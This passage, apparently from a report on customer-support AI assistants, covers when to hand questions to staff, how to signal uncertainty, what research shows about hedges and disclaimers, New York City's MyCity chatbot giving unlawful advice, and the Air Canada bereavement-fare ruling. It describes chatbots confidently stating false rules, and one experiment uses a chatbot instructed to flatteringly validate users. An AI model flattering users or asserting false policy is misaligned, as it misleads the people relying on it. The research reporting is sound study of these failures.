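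The formula makes the problem worse if the shop applies it mechanically. Suppose the long wait raises the cost of a handover from $6 to $50. The threshold for a $200 question then falls from 95 to 73 percent, so at night the assistant sends answers about refunds that would be much too doubtful to send during the day. The cost of waiting is real, but it depends partly on how many people the company chooses to employ, and the company should not be able to lower its standard of accuracy by cutting staff. Whether customers should have a right to reach a person is partly a legal question, and New York City has proposed a rule on it.

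A company also has options besides giving a doubtful answer or transferring the customer to an employee immediately. The assistant can quote the existing rule, explain what it leaves open, record the request so that no deadline passes, and say when the customer will get a reply. If this costs a net $15, the confidence threshold for answering a $200 question rises from 73 to 90 percent.

When employees are scarce, they should first take the questions where a handover saves the most, rather than taking questions in order of arrival. Each handover saves (1 − *p*)*c* − *pb* − *h*. With the original costs, handing over a question where a wrong answer costs $200 saves about $81 if the assistant has a 55 percent chance of getting it right, and $30 if it has an 80 percent chance.

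A delayed reply is no use to some customers, such as a passenger who has to decide within the hour whether to cancel a flight. For them, declining to answer can do as much harm as a wrong answer, and no confidence threshold solves the problem. A company whose customers face such deadlines needs staff on duty when they fall, or a written rule clear enough for the assistant to quote.

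## Telling the customer what is uncertain

When a company sends a customer a doubtful answer, or has her wait for an employee instead, it should tell her what is uncertain. It can do this with an uncertainty signal, which is wording or a mark that shows how doubtful a particular answer or part of an answer is. A disclaimer can't show this because it is the same on every reply. What the company should tell her depends on the source of the doubt.

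### Three kinds of doubt

An assistant can be unsure about the customer's situation, what the company's policy is, or whether it has interpreted the policy correctly. The easiest way to tell these apart is to ask who could resolve the uncertainty.

When a customer can supply a missing detail, the assistant should ask for it, but only if her answer could change the reply. For example, if she wants to return headphones and doesn't say whether they work, the assistant should ask, because the shop may treat faulty goods differently. It shouldn't ask what colour they are, because that wouldn't change the reply.

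If the headphones work and she has opened them, the returns page doesn't answer the question, because it covers only unopened goods. The assistant should quote the rule and point out what it leaves open. If the returns page gives 30 days and the app's help page gives 28, the assistant should quote both. "I'm not sure" would describe either case poorly, because the assistant may be certain that the gap or conflict exists. In both cases, someone at the shop has to decide what the rule is.

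Sometimes the page settles the question, but the assistant may have misread it. Suppose the headphones came in a set with a $15 case, and the page requires customers to return sets complete unless the part they keep cost less than $20. The assistant answers several times and contradicts itself about whether she can keep the case. Any employee could read the rule and tell her, so the assistant should hand her over to one. A clarifying question would waste her time, and it would be false to tell her that no rule exists.

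A single confidence figure doesn't show why the assistant is uncertain. "60 percent confident" could mean that the customer left something out, that the shop has no rule, or that the assistant had trouble interpreting a sentence. When there are several doubts, it usually makes sense to start with the customer's facts. If the headphones turn out to be faulty, the lack of a rule on opened goods may no longer matter.

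### Four replies to the headphones question

Suppose the customer writes on day 35 that she has opened her headphones and would like to return them. The assistant could send any of these replies:

| Type | Reply |
|---|---|
| Confident and false | "Yes, you have 60 days to return your headphones." |
| Vaguely hedged | "I'm not completely sure, but it looks as though you have 60 days. Please check our terms." |
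| Specific about the gap | "Our returns page accepts unopened goods within 30 days. It has no rule for opened goods. I have asked the returns team, who will reply by noon tomorrow, and recorded today as the date of your request. Please keep the box and the receipt." |
| Clarifying | "Do the headphones work properly, or is something wrong with them? We handle faulty goods separately." |

The first reply gives her no reason to check anything or to keep the box.

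The vaguely hedged answer still contains the same false statement. The customer learns that something may be wrong, but she can't tell whether the doubt is about the 60 days, the opened box or the sale. If she follows the advice, she may find the expired holiday page, which has the same error. If she takes the hedge as a polite refusal, she may give up on a return that the staff would have accepted.

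With the specific reply, she knows which rule exists, what is missing, who will decide and when. She can keep the box and put off buying a replacement. She can also object that the website offers 60 days, which would alert the shop to its old page. But she has no answer yet, and an employee has to supply one.

The clarifying question takes her a few seconds to answer and gives her no false information to act on. But if the headphones work, the question only postpones the problem, because the assistant still has to send the specific reply.

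### What vague hedges do

Experiments on hedging have mostly tested wording like the second reply. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

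First-person hedges raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9 to 72.8 percent. With impersonal hedges it was 67.9 percent, which could be chance. People who never saw the AI did best, at 74.2 percent. An exploratory analysis separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong:

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
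| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges reduced over-reliance, but about half of the participants who saw a hedged wrong answer still gave a wrong answer. Hedges, especially impersonal ones, also caused some under-reliance.

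Participants who saw impersonal hedges thought more often than those who saw first-person hedges that the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information or that the question was hard (51.5 percent against 41.3 percent). Those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's own limitations (20.7 percent against 7.4 percent). A company could therefore use "our pages don't settle this" when the policy has a gap and "I may have misread this rule" when the assistant's interpretation is uncertain.

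Hedges had a far stronger effect when people saw no other information. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people saw trivia questions about capital cities with only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". They relied on the AI nearly 90 percent of the time when it sounded certain and chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time when it sounded doubtful. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI only from 79.5 to 73.4 percent, probably because participants also saw a full answer with details and links. A support reply is much closer to the medical answers, so a company should expect the smaller effect.

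Participants in the trivia game also relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" nearly 90 percent of the time. People therefore seem to treat an answer without a hedge as certain, although models often leave hedges out by default. The nine models the researchers tested in 2023 used wording that signaled certainty or doubt in only 5 percent of their answers unless the prompt asked for it. When the prompt did ask, 53 percent of the confidently worded multiple-choice answers were right, compared with 32 percent of the doubtful ones and 25 percent for random guessing.

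The same hedge can have different effects in different settings. In a later trivia game with 50 people per experiment, *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied less on a moderately confident phrase such as "I believe it's" when the AI usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. They also relied about 10 percent more on answers to questions that involved calculation, which in customer support could include working out a partial refund. Starting with "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by nearly 3 percent without making the answer any better. Many support assistants open this way, so a company should test its hedges together with its usual greeting.

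In everyday use, hedges seem to make little difference to how people reply. Biswas and Lin compared real chatbot answers with and without uncertain wording. Relative to acceptance, requests for support were 10 percent more common after hedged answers, and objections were 4 percent more common. In technical help, requests for support were 8 percent more common by the same measure, but objections were 14 percent less common. The data can't establish cause, because models may hedge more on questions where users would query the answer anyway. The transcripts also don't show whether users searched elsewhere.

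Refusals were much more strongly associated with objections. When users were looking for information, the ratio of objections to acceptance was almost three times as high after a refusal. This gives companies a reason to have their assistants decline questions with a specific reply, like the one about opened headphones, rather than a bare "I can't help with that".

### Letting the customer see the grounds for doubt

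A reply can also show the customer evidence that she can judge for herself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 US adults. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and recorded how often people agreed with it:

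| Answer came with | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. Compared with that row, explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

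This result is more encouraging than Li and Aral's finding that broken references increase trust as much as valid ones. The results probably differ because the sources here were all real and mostly accurate. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them.

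Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Among people given a correct answer without sources, 71.4 percent wrote a follow-up question when the answer had no explanation, compared with 28.2 percent when it had one. A customer who gets a fluent paragraph about returns may be less likely to ask whether the policy covers an opened box.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its figures were 213 million out of 430 million, about half. People agreed with 69.7 percent of the contradictory answers and 83.3 percent of the consistent wrong ones. Because the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a company should leave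 real conflicts visible. If two pages list different return periods, the assistant should show both instead of choosing one and writing a smooth justification.

### Words, percentages, colours and highlights

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of ways to display confidence. Each of 5,151 US adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no confidence display or with one of five: a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same message in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

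The displays had little effect. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They trusted the text label and the source icons more than the percentage. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the differences between displays disappeared. Participants didn't have to act on the answers, so the experiment can't show which display leads to better decisions.

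The evidence on colour and highlighting is indirect. Kim and colleagues summarise earlier work on percentages and on a music recommender that expressed confidence through wording and colour. Warren and colleagues summarise studies of highlighted text.

| Signal | What people did | What people reported | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | Gave more correct answers | Less desire to use the system | Kim and colleagues |
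| Impersonal hedge | Weaker effect, possibly chance | No clear change in desire to use it | Kim and colleagues |
| Percentage | Did better on tasks in a study of older AI systems | Less initial trust than with a text label | Kim and colleagues; Warren and colleagues |
| "High" or "low" label | Not measured | Small change in initial impressions | Warren and colleagues |
| Colour with wording | No added over-reliance when the signals were accurate | Most trust when the signals were accurate | Kim and colleagues |
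| Highlighted phrases | Less over-reliance but more under-reliance in one study | More trust and easier checking in another | Warren and colleagues |

This evidence best supports first-person wording as a way to change what people do with a chatbot's answers. So far, labels have been shown to change only people's impressions, mainly because participants in that experiment had no decision to make.

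Most of the eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but they disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. A shop that displays "85% confident" would have to explain the figure. In a reply about refunds, some customers might mistake it for the share of the price they will get back.

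Highlighting shows which part of a reply is doubtful. One interviewee suggested putting uncertain parts in bold and asking the reader to check them. But highlights and colours don't work in a phone call, and some people can't distinguish red from green. A sentence such as "the page doesn't mention opened goods" identifies the doubtful part in any medium.

### When the assistant asks first

Clarifying questions can resolve doubts about the customer's situation, but they may also make her less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip, each with a list of requirements. For half the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one plan that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In one scenario, the assistant could ask whether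 the person wanted to install a smart lock themselves, follow that preference, and still recommend a lock that would miss the one-week deadline.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

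People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better and that they had less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant hardly differed from the other group's, so a company that surveyed trust would have missed the effect. The effect was strongest on subjects the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60 percent of replies with an error on those subjects, compared with 43 percent of replies with an error on other subjects.

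The same could happen in the shop. Suppose the customer confirms that her headphones work, and the assistant replies, "Since your headphones work, you can return them within 60 days." The answer seems tailored to her because it uses her own information, and this makes the false part more convincing. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems run extra checks on the parts of a reply that build on the user's answers.

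These results are no reason to stop asking questions. The questions in the experiment were about preferences, and the researchers planted the same number of errors whether or not the assistant asked. Asking whether headphones are faulty can prevent an error because the right reply depends on the answer. At the experiment's acceptance rates, customers would accept fewer wrong replies overall if the question cut the assistant's errors by more than a quarter (39/52 = 0.75). A question that only makes the conversation feel more personal would not achieve that reduction.

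### When a hedge does more harm than good

A company may worry that hedging will put customers off. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. *Relying on the Unreliable* also found that the people whose ratings developers use to train models were biased against uncertain wording. A company that tunes its assistant on customers' ratings could therefore train it to drop useful hedges. But satisfaction is a poor guide to whether customers are well informed, since clarifying questions made people more satisfied even though they accepted more wrong replies.

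The loss of correct answers is a stronger objection, because a customer who doubts a correct "yes" may keep headphones she could have returned. Whether a hedge is worth this loss depends on how often the hedged answers are right. Let *p* be that share, *g* the gain in correct decisions when the assistant is wrong, and *l* the loss when it is right. The hedge improves decisions on average if:

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pl*

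*p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*)

In the medical experiment, a first-person hedge had a gain of 8.4 percentage points and a loss of 3.0, so it helps if fewer than about 74 percent of the hedged answers are right. For an impersonal hedge, the limit is about 57 percent. The shop's assistant from the previous section had four confidence groups, in which 95, 80, 55 and 30 percent of answers were right. A first-person hedge would help in the last two groups and do harm in the first two. The exact limits are unreliable because they come from only eight questions. They also assume that accepting a wrong answer is as bad for the customer as rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is worse, the company should hedge more often.

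Hedging an answer is also no substitute for passing the question to an employee. If an assistant is 80 percent likely to be right about a $200 return, it should pass the question on, because the threshold for answering was about 95 percent. Hedged answers suit lower-stakes questions, such as where to find a receipt, because the customer can easily try the answer and ask again.

These signals depend on the assistant's confidence estimate. If the assistant assigns high confidence to the expired 60-day figure, it will give that answer without a hedge. Customers who are used to seeing hedges on doubtful replies might then trust it even more. The medical experiment found no sign of this, but it lasted only eight questions. People who saw hedges on other answers did no worse on unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge.

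Misplaced confidence can keep doing harm after the AI's wording improves. In another part of the capital-city experiment, 25 people played 50 rounds. In the first 20, the AI sounded certain about five wrong answers. Their scores stayed lower in the remaining 30 rounds, even though the AI's wording then matched its accuracy. Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further when a wrong answer came with a high-confidence signal.

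If a company hedged every reply, the hedge would become another disclaimer. The *Rel-A.I* experiment showed that people judge a phrase against the assistant's usual tone, so they would learn little from an "I believe" on every reply. Some participants in the medical experiment already suspected that the AI hedged to avoid responsibility.

A company can test its uncertainty signal by comparing the error rates of answers that carry it and answers that don't. If the shop hedged only the two least reliable groups, 53 percent of the 300 hedged answers would be wrong, against 9 percent of the other 700. A customer who saw a hedge would have good reason to check. If the shop hedged all 1,000 answers, 22.5 percent of them would be wrong, and the customer would have no way to tell which ones to check.

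## What disclaimers do to customers' judgement and behaviour

Many chat windows carry the line "AI can make mistakes". This disclaimer is the same for every answer, so a company can add it in minutes without estimating how doubtful any answer is. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to assistants that organisations offer to customers, patients and employees. It concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

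### Four notices that look alike

People often use "disclaimer" for any small print near a chatbot. The shop could display four different notices:

| Notice | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | "You are chatting with an AI assistant." | Tells the customer that no person is writing |
| Disclaimer | "Our assistant can make mistakes." | Warns about all answers equally |
| Uncertainty signal | "Our returns page has no rule for opened goods." | Shows that this answer is doubtful, and why |
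| Exclusion term | "We accept no liability for the assistant's answers." | Tries to limit what the shop owes |

A single sentence can be a label, a disclaimer and an exclusion term at once, as in "This AI assistant may be wrong, and we accept no liability for its answers." Experiments can show whether the label and disclaimer change what customers do, but courts decide whether the exclusion term protects the shop.

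A warning that appears only on answers about returns is a borderline case of a disclaimer. It is informative if the assistant makes more mistakes about returns than about other subjects. But a customer who asks only about returns sees the same warning on right and wrong answers, so for her it works as a disclaimer.

### What a fixed notice can and cannot change

Suppose the shop's assistant gives 1,000 answers and 5 percent of them are wrong. With a banner on every answer, the customer still faces a 5 percent chance of error whichever answer she reads. Now suppose the shop uses an uncertainty signal instead, which appears on 60 percent of the wrong answers and, by mistake, on 10 percent of the right ones:

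| Notice | Answers with it | Wrong among them | Answers without it | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner on everything | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 0 | none |
| Uncertainty signal | 125 | 30 (24%) | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |

This signal misses 20 of the 50 errors, and most of the answers it marks are right. Even so, a marked answer is about ten times as likely to be wrong as an unmarked one. The general rule is:

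odds of error with the notice = odds before × (share of wrong answers that carry it ÷ share of right answers that carry it)

Before any notice, the odds that an answer is false are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. An uncertainty signal that appears on 60 percent of false answers and 10 percent of correct ones multiplies those odds by 60/10 = 6. They become 6 to 19, which is a 24 percent chance that the answer is false. The banner appears on all answers, false or correct, so it multiplies the odds by 100/100 = 1 and leaves them at 1 to 19. Larger print or sterner wording would not change that, because the banner would still be on every answer.

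The difference between the banner and the signal matters when checking takes effort. Suppose a check costs the customer $1 of her time and always reveals an error, and acting on a wrong answer costs her $10. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 10 percent. With the banner, as far as customers can tell, every answer has the same 5 percent chance of being wrong, so those who reason this way check nothing and lose $500 on the 50 errors. Checking all 1,000 answers would cost $1,000. With the signal, they spend $125 checking the marked answers and lose $200 on the 20 errors it missed, for a total of $325.

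A banner can still help a customer who thought the assistant couldn't be wrong, because without it she wouldn't have checked the answer. If a $200 refund depends on the answer, spending $1 to check it is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above half a percent. If the banner leads her to check an answer with a 5 percent chance of error, she is $9 better off on average.

A customer who reads that an assistant "can make mistakes" doesn't know how often it makes them. The warning is as true of an assistant that is wrong once in 1,000 answers as of one that is wrong once in three. She could use a disclaimer with an error rate, such as "In our last audit, 1 in 20 answers was wrong", to decide whether checking an answer is worth her time.

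### What people already know

The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" tells most people something they already believe. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the US. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18 percent said that it rarely does, and 2 percent said that it never does.

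The survey asked about generative AI in general, though. Someone who distrusts ChatGPT on history may still assume a shop's assistant knows the shop's return policy. A disclaimer could correct that assumption, particularly if it mentions the policy, but the survey doesn't show how many customers assume this.

People who know that AI makes errors don't necessarily check for them either. About three quarters of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking said they did it at least sometimes. This is consistent with how rarely people open cited sources, since someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say "sometimes". Some said they didn't check because it took time and they used AI to be quick. Others had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers. About 11 percent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. An invented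 rule such as "45 days for store credit" wouldn't prompt them to check, because it looks like an ordinary shop rule.

Kelley and colleagues also had people highlight the phrases they liked and disliked in sample notices. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes" and by 4 to 1 for "Verify the results". The researchers, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, recommend that companies avoid vague, repeated warnings and give specific advice on how to check results. They add that new users may need more frequent reminders. A phrase that people like may still not change what they do, and finding out whether it does requires an experiment.

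### When a warning helps people spot errors

The best evidence for disclaimers comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). They showed 419 people in the US 18 questions each, with answers written by GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six had subtle false details and six had glaring ones. In one case, the subtle version changed "white" to a "pale violet hue", and the glaring version changed it to neon green. Half the participants also saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

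| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy of true answers (out of 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Rated accuracy of subtly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Rated accuracy of glaringly false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Subtly false answers recognised as inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Glaringly false answers recognised as inaccurate | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered belief in false answers without lowering belief in true ones, but the effect was small. With the warning, participants still failed to recognise as false 68 out of 100 subtly false answers, the kind most like a wrong return period, compared with 75 without it. The warning didn't make participants any less likely to "like" or share false answers.

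The notice had different effects on true and false answers, although it was identical for both and participants could not have learned from it which answers were false. It probably prompted them to compare each answer with what they already knew, and on general questions they knew enough to catch some errors. That would reconcile this result with the arithmetic. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that motivation doesn't help people who lack the ability or prior knowledge to detect an error, and that their participants may have had more of both than the public. A customer usually doesn't already know whether a shop allows 30 or 60 days, so the same warning would leave her doubting both figures.

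Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured decisions instead of ratings. They gave 400 people two kinds of problem: logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and photographs of jars in which they had to estimate the number of beans. Participants answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the AI might lack information about their situation. On the logic questions, when the advice differed from people's first answer, they reacted as follows:

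| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the advice when it was right | 66% | 71% |
| Switched to the advice when it was wrong | 56% | 44% |

The researchers' main measure divides the first rate by the second, so a higher number means people distinguish better between good and bad advice. It rose from 1.17 to 1.62. None of the other interventions they tested, such as highlighting uncertain words, improved it significantly. On the jars, the disclaimer made people move less towards the advice overall, but it didn't make them significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

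The positive result is also weaker than it looks. Of the twelve comparisons Bo and colleagues made on this measure, only this one was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). If there were no real effects, twelve independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about 39 percent of the time. The chance is lower here because some of the tests overlap, but it is too high to ignore. People who saw the disclaimer also didn't get significantly more of the logic questions right in the end.

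The disclaimer did seem to improve judgement in one respect. On the logic questions, people who saw it gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice, a difference no other group showed. A customer who is less sure of a wrong answer may be more likely to take precautions, such as keeping the box and receipt, though the experiment did not test this.

### When people doubt the assistant and follow it anyway

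Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which studies often treat as the same thing. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only whether people acted on the answer, so it is hard to tell at which step a warning failed. In one trial they describe, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice as much as they did without the notice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

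*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which found the same gap between doubt and action. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the person had done as justified. One group saw no banner, and another saw the label "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth read the same warning plus a statement that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

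The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their interest in using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw them were about as convinced that they had been in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The study could have missed a small effect on how right people felt, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

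This experiment was about flattery, and people have reasons to hold on to a favourable view of themselves that they don't have for holding on to a false claim that they have 60 days to return a purchase. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether a label such as "This chatbot is AI, and may make mistakes" has similar limits for hallucinations. Their result does show that a company can't judge a disclaimer by asking customers how much they trust the assistant, because trust can fall while the assistant's influence stays the same.

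A longer explanation doesn't necessarily work better than a banner. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian high school students worked through eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Some first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly, which is far longer than people usually spend on a disclaimer. These students accepted 49 percent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they rejected 37 percent of the correct suggestions, compared with 19 percent in the other group.

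With 36 students, these percentages are very uncertain. Still, the study illustrates a problem that tends to be hard to see in larger ones: people can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. Students rejected 69 wrong suggestions in total, and in 47 of those cases they then chose another wrong answer. Similarly, a customer who distrusts "60 days" still doesn't know how long she has.

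More specific warnings may work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people who learned where an AI system tended to fail got better at detecting its errors on three kinds of task. A shop could try this with a notice such as "Our assistant often makes mistakes about opened goods and sets", but it would first have to audit the assistant's answers to check that this is true.

Some people may take a disclaimer as a reason for trust. One participant in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) said that it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence. The idea is plausible, but the study offers little support for it. It had only 52 participants, mostly male and highly educated, and found no significant difference between small, bold and banner disclaimers. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared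 with 3.40 for the highest-rated placement, so the question hardly measured the disclaimer's effect.

### Why the effect in customer support may be smaller

Even the modest benefits in these experiments may not carry over to a shop's chat window. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment had to rate the accuracy of every answer, so they were already thinking about errors, while customers are thinking about their refund. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, participants worked out their own answer before seeing the advice, which gave them something to compare it with. The researchers point out that answering first may itself make people more careful.

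People also stop noticing a warning they see all the time. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and caution that the effect of a fixed disclaimer may not last. Their participants answered four questions in about ten minutes, whereas customers see similar disclaimers on chatbot replies for months or years, and most of those replies turn out to be fine. None of these experiments ran long enough to measure how quickly the effect fades.

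Urgency probably weakens a disclaimer further, because the customer has little time to check the answer. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who spent longer on the wrong suggestions accepted fewer of them, though the extra time may not have been the cause.

The greatest difference between study participants and customers is that a customer may have no independent way to check an answer. Participants could test advice on a logic question by reasoning it through, but a customer can't work out how long a shop accepts returns that way. She has to rely on the shop's website, which may still show the expired holiday page, or on its staff, whom she may have been trying to reach when she got the chatbot. A disclaimer telling her to verify the answer is useful only if the shop gives her a reliable way to do so.

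Some differences between the experiment and customer service might make a reminder more useful to customers. Bo and colleagues' participants could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents and were not supposed to look anything up. A customer may have $200 at stake and can at least open the returns page, so a reminder might lead her to check the answer. Blanchard and colleagues note that field studies of assistants like these are rare, so it is unclear how far the differences in each direction offset each other.

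A company could test whether a disclaimer changes what its customers do by showing it to a random half of them for a few months and recording how many in each half open the policy page or ask for an employee. When an audit later finds a false answer, the company could compare how many customers in each half acted on it, then contact all of those customers to put the mistake right.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

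A company that posts a disclaimer usually also advertises its assistant, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that the advertising can suppress the doubt the disclaimer is meant to raise. New York City's chatbot for business owners is a well-documented example. New York City (2023) announced it that October as a way to get "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was part of MyCity, a project to combine the city's online services.

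Five months later, reporters tested it. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a repost of the March 2024 investigation, lists what they and a housing expert found. The chatbot said landlords did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, although the city bans such discrimination, with a minor exception for small buildings. It also said landlords could lock out tenants and rents had no limits. It told restaurant owners they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and employers they could take their workers' tips.

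The page already had a disclaimer, a small note saying that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", while other text on the page described it as trained to provide official information. The page also suggested checking answers against the chatbot's links, but the chatbot often provided none, so a business owner who took the warning seriously could have no links to check.

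"Occasionally" also understated the risk on particular questions. Ten members of The Markup's staff separately asked whether buildings had to accept housing vouchers, and all ten got the same false answer. The chatbot had once given a reporter the right answer, so it was not always wrong. But if the ten replies were independent, there was less than a 5 percent chance of ten errors in a row unless the chatbot got that question wrong more than about 74 percent of the time. A fixed notice describes at best the average risk over all questions, and the risk for a landlord asking about vouchers was much higher.

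The city kept the chatbot online after the investigation, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* for the Associated Press. It also strengthened the notice on the chatbot's page, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), calling the chatbot a beta product, telling visitors to double-check its answers and warning them not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The chatbot still gave false answers. When a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes, contradicting the notice.

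The new notice also conflicted with the purpose of the service. The city had promoted the chatbot as a source of guidance on complying with regulations and avoiding fines. A business owner who asks whether she may refuse cash wants to know what the law requires, but if she followed the notice, she could not use the answer for that. Earlier that month, the commissioner responsible for small businesses had told a panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust". He had also mentioned Air Canada's chatbot and said such a thing could not happen to government.

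City officials defended the chatbot by pointing to its disclaimer. A spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the site informed users of potential risks and encouraged them to double-check, and that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the people who got false answers checked them. The Markup noted that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false information, so we can't tell from this case how well the notice worked. The case does show that a chatbot can keep giving false answers about the law after a city makes its warning much more explicit.

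The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the questions the chatbot would answer. By January 2026, visitors had to accept its limitations before using it, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). That month the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars and listed it among possible budget savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down, and its page directed visitors to the main city website.

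## How courts have treated chatbots' false statements

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, made the airline pay for its chatbot's false statement about refunds. Courts in Germany, the United States and China have since ruled on false statements by AI systems, and the AI developer won in two of those cases. Warnings about errors helped both developers, but both ran general chatbots, not customer-support assistants.

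### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after travel.

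Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link, and the airline still did not pay.

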